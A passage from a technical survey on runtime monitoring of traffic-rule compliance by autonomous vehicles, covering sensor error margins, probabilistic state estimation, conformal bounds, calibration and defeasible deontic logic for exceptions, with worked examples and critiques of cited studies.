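| 48.5 km/h | None | Those above 47.0 |
| 50.0 km/h | Those up to 51.5 | Those above 48.5 |
| 51.5 km/h | Those up to 53.0 | None |

Using the first and last limits together reproduces the interval verdicts: "satisfied" up to 48.5, "violated" above 51.5 and "inconclusive" in between. The tightened limit serves as the stricter substitute norm that a monitor needs to confirm compliance, and the loosened one resembles the substitute norms of Alechina and colleagues.

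Finkbeiner and colleagues let the engineer choose any point in between by setting an overlap percentage. The monitor raises an alarm if more than that share of the possible range lies beyond the limit. For the reading of 48.8, the range is 3 km/h wide and 0.3 km/h of it is above 50, an overlap of 10 per cent. With a threshold of 0 per cent, the monitor for R3 flags readings above 48.5. Raising the threshold to 50 per cent means it flags only readings above 50, as it would if it ignored the error. The overlap is not a probability, because the error model gives only the maximum error and not how likely each error is.

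The number of compliant runs flagged by a tightened limit depends mainly on how many vehicles travel just below the real limit. A vehicle that never exceeds 47 km/h triggers no false alarms, but one that holds a steady 49 km/h with a perfectly accurate sensor is flagged at every reading. Drivers who aim for the limit will often be in this range. If the noise varies, longer drives are more likely to be falsely flagged, because at a true speed of 48 km/h a single error above 0.5 km/h is enough to flag the run.

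None of these papers counts false alarms from a tightened speed limit in real traffic. The closest evidence is a test in which Finkbeiner and colleagues repeated Kallwies and colleagues' emissions experiment on a recorded drive. They counted the drive as valid only if it was certainly valid, which has the same effect as tightening every requirement. With enough noise, the monitor could no longer confirm that the drive was valid. They found that the drive was close to breaking a requirement even before they added noise, and that much of the uncertainty came from "if … then" conditions in the specification that the noisy readings left undecided.

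Tightening a norm to allow for measurement error means making its requirement stricter and widening the condition under which the norm applies, so some thresholds may rise while others fall. Suppose vehicles must keep to 30 km/h within 10 metres of a crossing, and measurements can be wrong by 1.5 km/h and 1 metre. To miss no violation, the monitor has to lower the speed limit to 28.5 km/h and apply it from 11 metres.

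An engineer who tightens a rule must also assume the worst combination of errors unless they work out how the errors are related. For the rule about slowing between two signs, separate errors of 1.5 km/h in the two speed measurements would raise the required drop from 5 to 8 km/h, and the monitor would flag the vehicle with a measured drop of 5.5 km/h. If the error is a constant offset, it cancels out and the rule doesn't need tightening.

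Errors can also arise between samples. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that each value holds until the next one arrives. But if a vehicle can gain or lose 10 km/h in a second, its speed could peak at 51 km/h between two exact readings of 46 taken one second apart. Allowing for this would require tightening the limit by another 5 km/h or sampling more often.

### Comparing margins in different units

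A margin has the unit of the quantity it comes from, so combining two norms with "and" or "or" can mean comparing numbers in different units. Suppose a vehicle must keep to 50 km/h and stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. It travels at 47 km/h and is 12 metres behind, so the margins are 3 km/h and 2 metres. The formula for "and" takes the smaller number, 2, which suggests that the distance rule is closer to being broken. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the speed margin is 0.83 and the speed rule appears closer. The verdict stays the same because both margins are positive in any unit, but the ranking is meaningless because it depends on the units chosen.

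Dividing each margin by a reference amount removes the units, but somebody has to choose the reference. Dividing by the limit shows how much of the permitted range is left. The speed margin is then 6 per cent and the distance margin 20 per cent, so the speed rule is closer to being broken. Dividing by the sensor's maximum error shows how safe the verdict is from sensor error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres and the speedometer by up to 1.5 km/h, the distance margin equals one maximum error and the speed margin two, so the distance rule is closer to being broken.

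Some margins have no physical unit. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with reference images by converting both into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them. In one example, a robot's gripper must never be holding an object. The margins at four successive steps are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019. Because the norm applies at every step, its margin is the lowest of these, −0.019, and the robot has violated it. The sign can be used like that of any other margin, but 0.019 can't be converted into centimetres.

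Halder and colleagues face the same difficulty in planning a route for a vehicle that cannot comply with every rule at once. They point out that weights for combining rules often require normalisation, depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. Their planner ranks the rules and uses a lower rule's margin only to choose between routes that are equal on all the higher ones, so it never has to compare metres with kilometres per hour. A monitor can avoid the comparison more simply by reporting each norm's margin separately, in that norm's own unit.

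## The probability that a norm was violated

A set of possible runs doesn't show how likely each run is. If a vehicle enters a crossing while a parked van hides the far half, a sound monitor returns "inconclusive" for R1 both on an empty country road and outside a school. A monitor with a probability model can distinguish the two cases. The probability it returns can help the vehicle decide whether to brake, but it isn't strictly a verdict, because any figure between 0 and 100 per cent leaves both outcomes open. For that figure to be reliable, the model has to be right about how often events happen as well as which events can happen.

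### One report and one decision

Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing 5 per cent of the time. The detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm 2 per cent of the time when the crossing is empty. Out of 100,000 moments, a pedestrian is present at 5,000, and the detector reports "clear" at 500 of them. The crossing is empty at the other 95,000, and the detector reports "clear" at 93,100 of them. The chance that a pedestrian is present despite a "clear" report is therefore 500 / 93,600, or 0.53 per cent. After a "pedestrian" report, the chance is 4,500 / 6,400, or 70 per cent.

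Whether 0.53 per cent justifies a warning depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a pedestrian, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed pedestrian. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The warning is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or 0.50 per cent, and the monitor should warn whether the detector reports "clear" or "pedestrian". A single report from this detector therefore cannot change the decision at that threshold. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99 per cent and a "clear" report is enough for the vehicle to proceed.

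### Following the crossing over time

A second report helps, but the pedestrian may have moved since the first. A hidden Markov model describes both the movement and the reports. It has a set of states that the monitor cannot observe, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a probability of each observation in each state. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption).

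Suppose a pedestrian on the crossing leaves within the next second with a probability of 19 per cent, and one steps onto an empty crossing with a probability of 1 per cent. (These figures keep the long-run share at 5 per cent.) The monitor updates its estimate in two steps, known as the forward algorithm:

1. Predict. After the first "clear" report, the chance of a pedestrian one second later is 0.53% × 0.81 + 99.47% × 0.01, or 1.43 per cent.
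2. Weight each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Second observation | Chance of a pedestrian | Warn at a threshold of 0.50%? |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 0.15% | No |
| No report | 1.43% | Yes |
| "Pedestrian" | 39% | Yes |

If no report arrives, the monitor skips the weighting step. The estimate then gradually moves back towards 5 per cent, because the old report becomes less relevant over time.

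### Adding the norm

The estimate so far concerns only the pedestrian. To calculate the probability of a violation, the monitor pairs each hidden state with a state of the norm's automaton and tracks the probability of each pair. R1's automaton has only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated".

Suppose the vehicle enters the crossing just after the first "clear" report. The probability that R1 is violated is then 0.53 per cent. A second later, the detector reports a pedestrian. The probability that somebody is on the crossing is now 39 per cent, but this includes only a 12 per cent probability that the pedestrian was already there when the vehicle entered. The rest is the probability that the pedestrian stepped out afterwards, which does not break R1. A monitor that tracked the pedestrian and the norm separately could not distinguish the two cases.

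Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, introduced this combination for monitoring computer programs. Recording every event slows a program down, so their monitor skips some events and estimates what it missed. They write α(i, m) for the joint probability of the observations so far, hidden state i and automaton state m. After a new observation o, the update is

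α′(j, n) = b_j(o) × Σ α(i, m) × A_ij.

Here A_ij is the probability of moving from hidden state i to j, and b_j(o) is the probability of observing o in state j. The sum covers every hidden state i and every automaton state m from which o moves the automaton to n. The probability that the norm holds is the total for the compliant automaton states divided by the total for all automaton states.

In their setting the automaton reads the events themselves, so its state is uncertain only after a gap. The monitor then averages over the events that could have occurred. In their example, a rover on Mars sends a command to an instrument, which should report success without first reporting failure. If the event after the command is missing, the model gives a 90 per cent chance that it was a success, 3 per cent that it was a failure and 7 per cent that it was neither. When the length of the gap is unknown,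 the monitor repeats this step for each possible length and weights each result by the probability of that length. When the locations of the gaps are unknown, it allows for a possible gap after every event.

### Can a model of normal behaviour show a violation?

A monitor that fills gaps with typical behaviour may fill them with compliant behaviour. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives an example where this matters. Robots are supposed to follow a protocol that begins with one of two messages, the first with a probability of 0.7 and the second with a probability of 0.3. The monitor misses that message but sees the next one, which the protocol allows only after the first of the two. Ancona and colleagues leave the probability of the first message at 0.7, because a robot could have sent the second message and then broken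 the protocol. Assuming that the robot complied would raise the probability to 1.

They also describe a second calculation, equivalent to the forward algorithm, that includes the probability of every observed event. For the same two messages it gives 0.42, because the observed message had a probability of 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is the probability of the whole sequence, whereas 0.7 reflects only the uncertainty due to the gap. Neither figure is the probability of a violation, because calculating that would require a model of how often robots break the protocol. Stoller and colleagues had such a model because they learned it from runs that included violations. For traffic, an engineer would need data on how often vehicles break each rule in the relevant circumstances.

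### Using samples instead of every state

The forward algorithm stores a probability for every pair of states, which becomes impractical with many hidden facts. A particle filter instead uses a random sample of possible states, called particles. It moves each particle at random according to the model, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, then draws a new sample in which particles with large weights appear more often. The share of particles in the "violated" state estimates the probability of a violation.

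Kalajdzic and colleagues (2013) apply this to programs whose monitoring switches on and off to limit delays. Ancona and colleagues report that the monitor can also observe part of the program's state at the end of a gap, which adds little overhead and narrows down what happened during the gap.

The main weakness of particle sampling for compliance checking is that violations are rare, so a sample can miss them. If the true probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.53 per cent, a sample of 100 independent particles has a 59 per cent chance of containing no pedestrian, and the monitor would report a risk of zero. With 1,000 particles, this happens about once in 200 times. An engineer therefore has to consider the alarm threshold when choosing the sample size.

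### Choices that have no probability

Engineers may have good data on how often a detector fails but none on how often a driver ignores an instruction to wait. A Markov decision process can represent both, because some of its steps are random and others are choices without a probability. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but the model assigns no probabilities to the vehicle's decisions.

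Each state has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. For any fixed way of making the choices, the monitor can calculate the expected risk given the observations. It reports the highest value over all ways of making them:

R(trace) = max over choices of Σ P(path | trace) × risk(last state of the path).

Suppose the perception system reports the vehicle on one side, then in the middle, then on the other side. Given these observations, the chance that the vehicle is still in the middle is 0.01 per cent under one set of driver choices and 2.9 per cent under another. A monitor that assigned a single invented probability to the driver's decision would hide this difference.

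If the model has no probabilities, the monitor needs only the set of possible states, as in the method of Cimatti and colleagues. If it has no open choices, one probability distribution is enough. If it has both, the monitor has to track a set of distributions, and Junges and colleagues prove that this set can grow exponentially. In their construction, a model with 2n + 1 states needs 2ⁿ distributions. Discarding small probabilities to shrink the set is unsafe. If the monitor drops a state and the next observation is possible only in that state, it will assign that observation a probability of zero, and the resulting error in the risk has no upper limit.

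An alternative to tracking distributions is to unroll the model for as many steps as the trace has and send every path that contradicts an observation back to the start. The highest probability of reaching a bad outcome in the new model equals the risk, and linear programming can compute it in polynomial time. Memory use still grows with the length of the trace, so the method suits short traces, such as a landing, better than long ones, such as a day's driving. The maximum is also pessimistic because it covers combinations of choices that no real driver would make.

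A small automaton built before the drive can also reduce computation during it, by raising an alarm whenever the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) give the first method that guarantees such an automaton is correct. They also prove that even checking whether a given automaton is correct is coNP-hard.

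### One second and the whole drive

A low risk at each moment can add up to a high risk over a drive. Suppose the monitor reports a 1 per cent chance of a violation for each second of a minute. If the seconds are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If they are fully dependent, so that either all of them contain a violation or none do, the chance is 1 per cent. If at most one second can contain a violation, the chance is 60 per cent. The expected number of seconds with a violation is 0.6 in all three cases.

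Two kinds of speedometer error show how this arises for R3. If the error varies from reading to reading, there is a new chance each second that the vehicle was speeding. If the error is a constant offset, a vehicle at a steady speed was speeding either throughout or not at all. The sequence of one-second probabilities is not enough to determine which case applies. The joint calculation with the norm's automaton accounts for the dependence, provided the hidden state includes the offset.

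The same distinction affects alarm thresholds. If a monitor raises an alarm only when the risk exceeds 0.5 per cent in a given second, the risk over a minute can reach 26 per cent without an alarm, assuming the risks in each second are independent. Under the same assumption, an engineer who wants a risk of at most 1 per cent over that minute has to allow no more than about 0.017 per cent per second.

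### Norms that contain a probability

In the examples so far, the norm is an ordinary rule and only the monitor's information is uncertain. Probabilistic signal temporal logic puts the probability into the norm itself:

P≥0.99 [G[0,10] (d ≥ d_min)].

This requires that, with a probability of at least 0.99, the distance d stays at or above the minimum for the next ten seconds. A vehicle can violate this norm without ever coming too close to anything. (Whether a high probability of breaking an ordinary rule is itself a breach is a separate, legal question.)

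Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, describe a monitor for this logic. It works in three stages:

1. Before the drive, the engineer supplies sensor readings together with the true values. The tool calculates the errors, either as differences or as ratios, and fits a probability distribution to them.
2. When a reading arrives during the drive, the tool uses this distribution to generate many possible true signals and computes the norm's margin on each.
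3. The share of signals with a positive margin estimates the probability of compliance. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could differ from the model's true value because the sample is finite.

By a standard bound, the tool needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples for its estimate to be within ε of the probability being estimated, with a probability of 1 − δ. An error of at most one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 18,445 samples. Very rare events need a different method, which repeatedly copies the samples closest to the event. For a collision probability of one in ten million, this method took 8.3 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 4,200 seconds for ordinary sampling. Even 8.3 seconds is too slow for a vehicle that has to react immediately.

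Quansah and Bonnah tested the tool on a simulated 15-minute drive of 8.2 kilometres. The vehicle had to stay within 0.3 metres of its lane position and more than 5 metres from obstacles, and to have at least a 0.99 probability of avoiding a collision over any ten-second window. After 347 seconds, it reached a congested intersection. It was still close enough to its lane position, but its probability of avoiding a collision had fallen to 0.94 because pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The monitor triggered an intervention that slowed the vehicle and increased its sideways clearance, and the probability was back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. The median processing time was 0.64 milliseconds per frame, against a deadline of 2 milliseconds.

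Quansah and Bonnah present this as a danger that a deterministic monitor misses. But the lateral limit concerns lane keeping, so complying with it is little evidence that pedestrians are safe. A fairer comparison would use a deterministic rule about the predicted distance to pedestrians. A single intersection also cannot show whether the true risk was 6 per cent, particularly since the vehicle changed course before the outcome could be observed.

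They also ran the tool on a physical vehicle's small onboard computer, where it checked 60 specifications 85 times a second for two hours without missing a deadline. This test shows that the tool is fast, but not that its probabilities are accurate. In the abstract they claim it is up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools, but in the conclusion they claim up to 10,000 times.

### Warning before the violation

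*ProbGuard* uses a Markov model to predict violations, not to fill gaps. It reduces each moment of a drive to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a red light is ahead, and counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. A countdown automaton tracks deadlines. During the drive, the monitor looks up the probability that no violation will follow from the current state and warns when this falls below a threshold.

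The researchers tested it in the Apollo driving simulator on seven scenarios that end in a violation. The table gives the average time in seconds between the warning and the violation, and the rate of false alarms on separate safe runs.

| Scenario | Warn below 0.3 | Warn below 0.5 | Warn below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
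| Red light, second case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which is too late for most manoeuvres. At that setting, the monitor raises an alarm only when the estimated chance of a violation exceeds 70 per cent. Under the rule that weighs false alarms against misses, this threshold would be right only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss, which hardly anyone would accept when the violation is a collision. The need for such a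 high threshold to avoid false alarms suggests that the estimates are too pessimistic for ordinary driving.

The training data may explain part of this. The researchers trained each model on only 30 runs of its scenario, although their own analysis showed that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require between 185 and 1,016 runs. The yellow-light rule gives the vehicle 10 seconds to stop, but the warning came almost 16 seconds before the violation, before the duty to stop began. The model had presumably learned how this scenario usually ends. Real traffic contains many situations that look similar at first but end safely.

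The comparison with an older monitor, REDriver, is also hard to interpret. REDriver warns when a margin becomes small, and in the collision scenarios it warned at most 1.71 seconds ahead. But *ProbGuard* gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, and a monitor can always warn earlier by warning more often. *ProbGuard* is more convincing when it argues that probabilities, unlike margins, can be compared across norms without choosing units.

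### Probability and severity

The probability of a violation does not reflect its severity, so a collision at walking pace counts the same as one at full speed. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines likelihood with severity. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, though some rules may be unranked relative to each other. Each rule has a measure of how badly a run violates it. Because the outcome of each plan is uncertain before a drive, each rule also has a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, and a tolerated level of risk. Only risk above that level counts against a plan.

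In her example, a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the vehicle does. Slowing at all adds a 0.9 per cent chance that someone crosses, and braking hard adds a further 1 per cent, because pedestrians think the vehicle is giving way. The severity of a collision is the square of the vehicle's speed on impact.

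| Plan | Chance someone steps out | Severity if they do | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has a better worst case than keeping going but is almost eight times worse on average. The other two plans avoid a collision altogether, but one does worse on traffic flow and comfort, and the other does worse on lane keeping. Any of the four plans can be the best, depending on the risk measure and the tolerated levels. For example, if the engineer accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the vehicle should keep going.

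The method ranks plans. It does not judge completed runs, which the original rulebooks can do once the facts are known. It is still relevant to monitoring, because a warning may change the behaviour that the monitor is predicting. For example, if the vehicle slows gently in response to a 0.1 per cent risk that someone steps out, that risk rises to 1 per cent.

### Guarantees without a model

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors instead of a probability model. Suppose an engineer has a program that predicts how close a vehicle will come to other road users, and 99 recorded drives on which to test it. For each drive, the engineer notes the largest amount by which the program overestimated the distance at any moment, then sorts the 99 results. If the 95th smallest is 1.2 metres, the engineer subtracts 1.2 metres from every new prediction. When the program predicts a minimum distance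 of 6.5 metres, the monitor reports a distance of at least 5.3 metres, which satisfies a 5-metre rule.

This bound holds for at least 95 per cent of new drives, however poor the prediction program is, though a poor program needs a larger correction. This is because the new drive's error has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest if it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. Each result is the largest error of a whole drive, so the bound covers every moment of the drive.

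The guarantee requires the recorded drives and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the drives is equally likely. Drives recorded in summer are not exchangeable with a drive in snow. Drives recorded before the monitor began to trigger braking are not exchangeable with later ones either, if the braking changes how other people behave. Some versions of the guarantee allow for a limited change in conditions, including one for signal temporal logic that *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites.

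Even when the condition holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all drives. The bound could hold on 99 per cent of motorway drives and only 80 per cent of drives past schools. A guarantee for drives past schools requires separate recordings of such drives, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 recordings.

### What a stated 0.99 is worth

A monitor is well calibrated if the probabilities it reports match how often the vehicle complies. For example, the vehicle should have complied in 99 per cent of the cases where the monitor reports a 0.99 probability of compliance.

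Stoller and colleagues tested how closely calculated probabilities of compliance match actual compliance. They simulated 200 runs of the Mars rover software, learned a six-state model from half of them and used the other half for the test. After removing 47 per cent of the events, they calculated the probability of compliance for each run, grouped runs with similar probabilities and compared each group's average probability with the share of its runs that had complied. The average difference was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135 when they ignored the gaps and checked the remaining events as if they were complete.

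The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable. The training and test runs came from the same simulator, every gap was one event long, and the researchers used the original recordings to assign each gap to the right command. An average error of two percentage points is also too large for a threshold of 0.50 per cent. A monitor can be well calibrated over the range from 0 to 1 and still be wrong by a factor of four at the low probabilities that matter for decisions about pedestrians.

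In the crossing example, the 0.53 per cent figure depends on the detector's miss rate and on how common pedestrians are. Small changes in either alter the decision at a threshold of 0.50 per cent.

| Pedestrians present | Detector misses | Chance of a pedestrian after "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.53% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 7.1% |

A detector whose miss rate was measured in daylight may well miss 30 per cent of pedestrians at night. If the perception system is overconfident in this way, the error carries through every later calculation, even when the arithmetic is exact.

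Repeated reports can make the problem worse. Suppose the detector reports "clear" three times in quick succession while nobody moves. If its misses are independent, the chance of a pedestrian falls to 0.006 per cent. But if the pedestrian is standing behind the van, the detector will miss them every time, and the second and third reports add no information. If all misses have a lasting cause like this, the chance is still 0.53 per cent, almost a hundred times higher. A model that includes the van in the hidden state avoids the mistake of treating these misses as independent.

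Simulating more samples does not reduce any of these errors. SENTIL's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true probability in 95 per cent of tests, but those tests used synthetic models whose true probabilities Quansah and Bonnah knew. On a street, the interval around 0.94 would account only for sampling error, not for a wrong model of how pedestrians walk.

To check calibration on real roads, an engineer needs about 300 independent occasions without a violation to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that a stated 0.99 probability of compliance is not too high. The engineer must also establish what happened each time, which is difficult when the uncertainty arose because nobody could see behind the van. Stoller and colleagues knew what had happened because they had deleted the events themselves. A test vehicle could similarly withhold data from some of its sensors from the monitor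 and use it afterwards as a reference, though this would not reveal pedestrians that all the sensors missed.

Until such data exist, an engineer can give the monitor ranges instead of single figures. If pedestrians are present 1 to 20 per cent of the time and the miss rate is 10 to 30 per cent, the risk after a "clear" report is between 0.10 and 7.1 per cent. The threshold of 0.50 per cent lies inside this range, so the decision to warn depends on assumptions that cannot be checked from the sensor readings.

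## Exceptions and conflicting norms when the context is unknown

A monitor may be unable to determine compliance even when the sensors have recorded everything they can. Suppose the rules forbid crossing a solid centre line except to pass a car that has broken down, and a vehicle crosses the line to pass a stopped car. The monitor has an exact record of both vehicles' positions and speeds, and of the moment the first wheel crossed the line. The crossing broke the rule if the stopped car was queueing, but not if it had broken down. The record is the same in both cases because no sensor on the passing vehicle can measure whether another car's engine works.

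An engineer could write the exception into the formula, and a possible-run monitor would then return "inconclusive". But a traffic code contains many exceptions, often in separate articles, and some have exceptions of their own. The engineer would have to rewrite the formula for each new one. Researchers who work on law and computing therefore often write rules and exceptions separately and use a logic that determines which prevails.

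### Defeasible deontic logic

A deontic logic has operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless the known facts establish an exception or bring a stronger rule into play. Defeasible deontic logic combines the two. A paper on traffic rules in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) lists its five components:

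- facts, such as "the line is solid";
- strict rules, whose conclusion always follows, such as "a lorry is a vehicle";
- defeasible rules, written with the arrow ⇒;
- defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite, such as "if the driver is standing in the road, do not conclude that the car is queueing";
- a superiority relation, which ranks rules that conflict.

The passing example needs four defeasible rules.

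| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Line | solid line ⇒ F cross |
| Pass | solid line, car broken down ⇒ P cross |
| Lights | car stopped, hazard lights on ⇒ car broken down |
| Queue | car stopped, more stopped cars ahead of it ⇒ car not broken down |

"Pass" is stronger than "Line". "Lights" and "Queue" have no ranking.

A conclusion follows in the logic only if some rule for it has all its conditions met and every rule for the opposite conclusion fails. An opposing rule fails if the facts do not establish one of its conditions or if a stronger rule overrides it.

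Before the camera detects hazard lights, the only facts are a solid line and a stopped car. "Line" applies. The only rule that conflicts with it, "Pass", requires a breakdown, which has not been established, so the prohibition stands and the monitor reports a violation. Once the camera detects hazard lights, "Lights" establishes the breakdown. "Pass" then applies and overrides "Line", so the vehicle was allowed to cross.

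| Known facts | Has the car broken down? | Conclusion | Verdict on the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid line, stopped car | Not established | F cross | Violated |
| The same, with hazard lights | Yes | P cross | Satisfied |
| The same, with hazard lights and cars ahead | Not established | F cross | Violated |

One added fact reverses the conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic because extra premises never remove a conclusion. A defeasible verdict of "violated" is therefore provisional, and the monitor must be able to withdraw it. By contrast, further observations cannot overturn a possible-run monitor's verdicts while the assumptions hold.

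In the last row of the table, the evidence of a breakdown conflicts. Drivers at the end of a queue sometimes switch on their hazard lights to warn the traffic behind. If the camera also shows stopped cars ahead, "Lights" and "Queue" both apply, and the logic accepts neither conclusion, a behaviour called sceptical. It still finds that the vehicle was forbidden to cross, because "Pass" fails without an established breakdown and nothing then opposes "Line". In ambiguity-propagating variants of the logic, a disputed breakdown blocks "Line" as well. These variants conclude neither that the vehicle was forbidden to cross nor that it was permitted to, which a monitor can report as "inconclusive".

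Real traffic law contains many exceptions of this kind. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic* (2023). One rule forbids passing to the right of certain long vehicles while they are turning right and signalling, "unless it is safe to do so". They broke each rule into statements that are either true or false, separated rules that define terms from rules that oblige, forbid or permit, and then ranked the rules by priority.

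It is easy to get an "unless" wrong when formalising a rule by hand. As quoted, a companion rule lifts the ban on passing to the left when the long vehicle is turning left, but the formal version imposes the ban in that case. The formal version is probably right, because the rule addresses the danger of squeezing past on the inside of a long vehicle as it turns.

They compared their program's decisions with the judgements of drivers and driving instructors. Agreement was around 85 per cent in clear cases and 59 per cent in borderline ones. They had expected about 50 per cent in borderline cases, which people also find hard. A coin toss would also agree with people half the time on a question with two answers, so this result is weak evidence of how well the program decides hard cases.

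### When nobody has proved the exception

When no hazard lights are visible but a breakdown is still possible, the monitor must either assume there was none, leave the verdict open, or presume one answer unless evidence rebuts it.

Logic programs make the first choice by default. If the program cannot derive "broken down", it proceeds as if the car had not broken down. As with facts missing from the sensor data, treating an excuse as absent produces false violations. If the exception has its own exception, the same default can make the monitor miss a violation. Suppose passing a broken-down car is forbidden when a vehicle is oncoming, and a bend hides an oncoming van. The program treats the van as absent and still permits the pass, so the monitor reports no violation.

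Leaving the verdict open is sound if the engineer has listed every exception, but the monitor can then report a violation only after ruling out all of them. If the list includes police instructions and medical emergencies, the monitor may never be able to rule them all out, and a vehicle that repeatedly crosses solid lines with no valid exception would receive only "inconclusive" verdicts.

A presumption resembles a default in a logic program, except that the designer chooses, for each exception, whether to presume that it applies and how much evidence is needed to rebut that presumption. Courts work similarly. According to Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, anyone who claims in law that a norm does not apply must give reasons. They represent this claim as a counter-norm based on a higher-ranking legal principle.

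To compare the errors, suppose vehicles cross the line to pass 100 stopped cars, of which 20 have broken down and 80 are queueing. Hazard lights are on at 15 of the broken-down cars and 4 of the queueing ones. Eight broken-down cars have a warning triangle behind them, and no queueing car does. The camera can see the rest of the queue for 60 of the queueing cars, and it sees no queue at any of the broken-down ones.

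| Treatment | False violations | Missed violations | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no breakdown unless hazard lights are on | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Give a verdict only if a triangle or a visible queue proves it | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Presume a queue unless there is a triangle | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Presume a breakdown unless a queue is visible | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The two presumptions together get exactly the 32 inconclusive crossings wrong, 12 in one direction and 20 in the other. A presumption therefore adds no information about them and only determines who bears the error. It makes sense to place the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce evidence, which here is usually the passing vehicle, since its cameras were closest.

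A norm can also apply to a degree. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, describe a firefighting agent that must abandon a rescue if the situation is too risky. The agent believes to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky and, after hearing three experts who disagree about the norm, gives it an importance of 0.64. The norm instance then holds to degree 0.32, the product of the two. This number helps the agent weigh the norm against its wish to save more victims, but it would be hard to interpret when monitoring compliance, because an undisputed norm whose condition is unlikely could receive the same number as a disputed norm whose condition is fairly likely.

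### Duties that arise from a breach

Some norms apply only once another has been broken. Suppose a rule set forbids collisions and requires a driver who has caused one to stop and report it. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Defeasible deontic logic can write the two as a chain:

not collide ⊗ stop and report

The obligation not to collide holds from the start. If the facts show that the driver has broken it, the obligation to stop and report takes effect. A driver who stops has still broken the first norm but has compensated for the breach, whereas one who drives on has broken two. (Many traffic codes impose the duty to stop on everyone involved, whoever was at fault. The trigger is then the collision itself, and doubt about it has the same effect.)

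Now suppose a vehicle feels a bump in the dark, and the monitor cannot tell whether it hit the kerb or a bicycle.

| What the vehicle hit | It stops and reports | It drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle | One breach, with compensation | Two breaches |
| The kerb | No breach | No breach |

If the vehicle stops and reports, the monitor can confirm that it met the second duty, whatever it hit. If it drives on, both verdicts are inconclusive, because the second duty applies only if the collision happened. In that case the vehicle committed either two breaches or none, and a monitor that stores two separate "inconclusive" verdicts does not record this link. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the bump was a bicycle, the chance of two breaches is also 30 per cent, not the 9 per cent obtained by multiplying the two probabilities.

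A monitor that wrongly assumes a norm has been breached may impose a repair duty that does not exist. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, counted how often this happened with a simulated robot arm pushing a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube had to stay out of the centre cell, and if it entered, the arm had to move it to the nearest legal cell. Over 400 runs, the legal rules imposed this repair duty 129 times. In 68 of those cases (53 per cent), the cube had never been in the centre, and the system had misjudged its position from the camera image.

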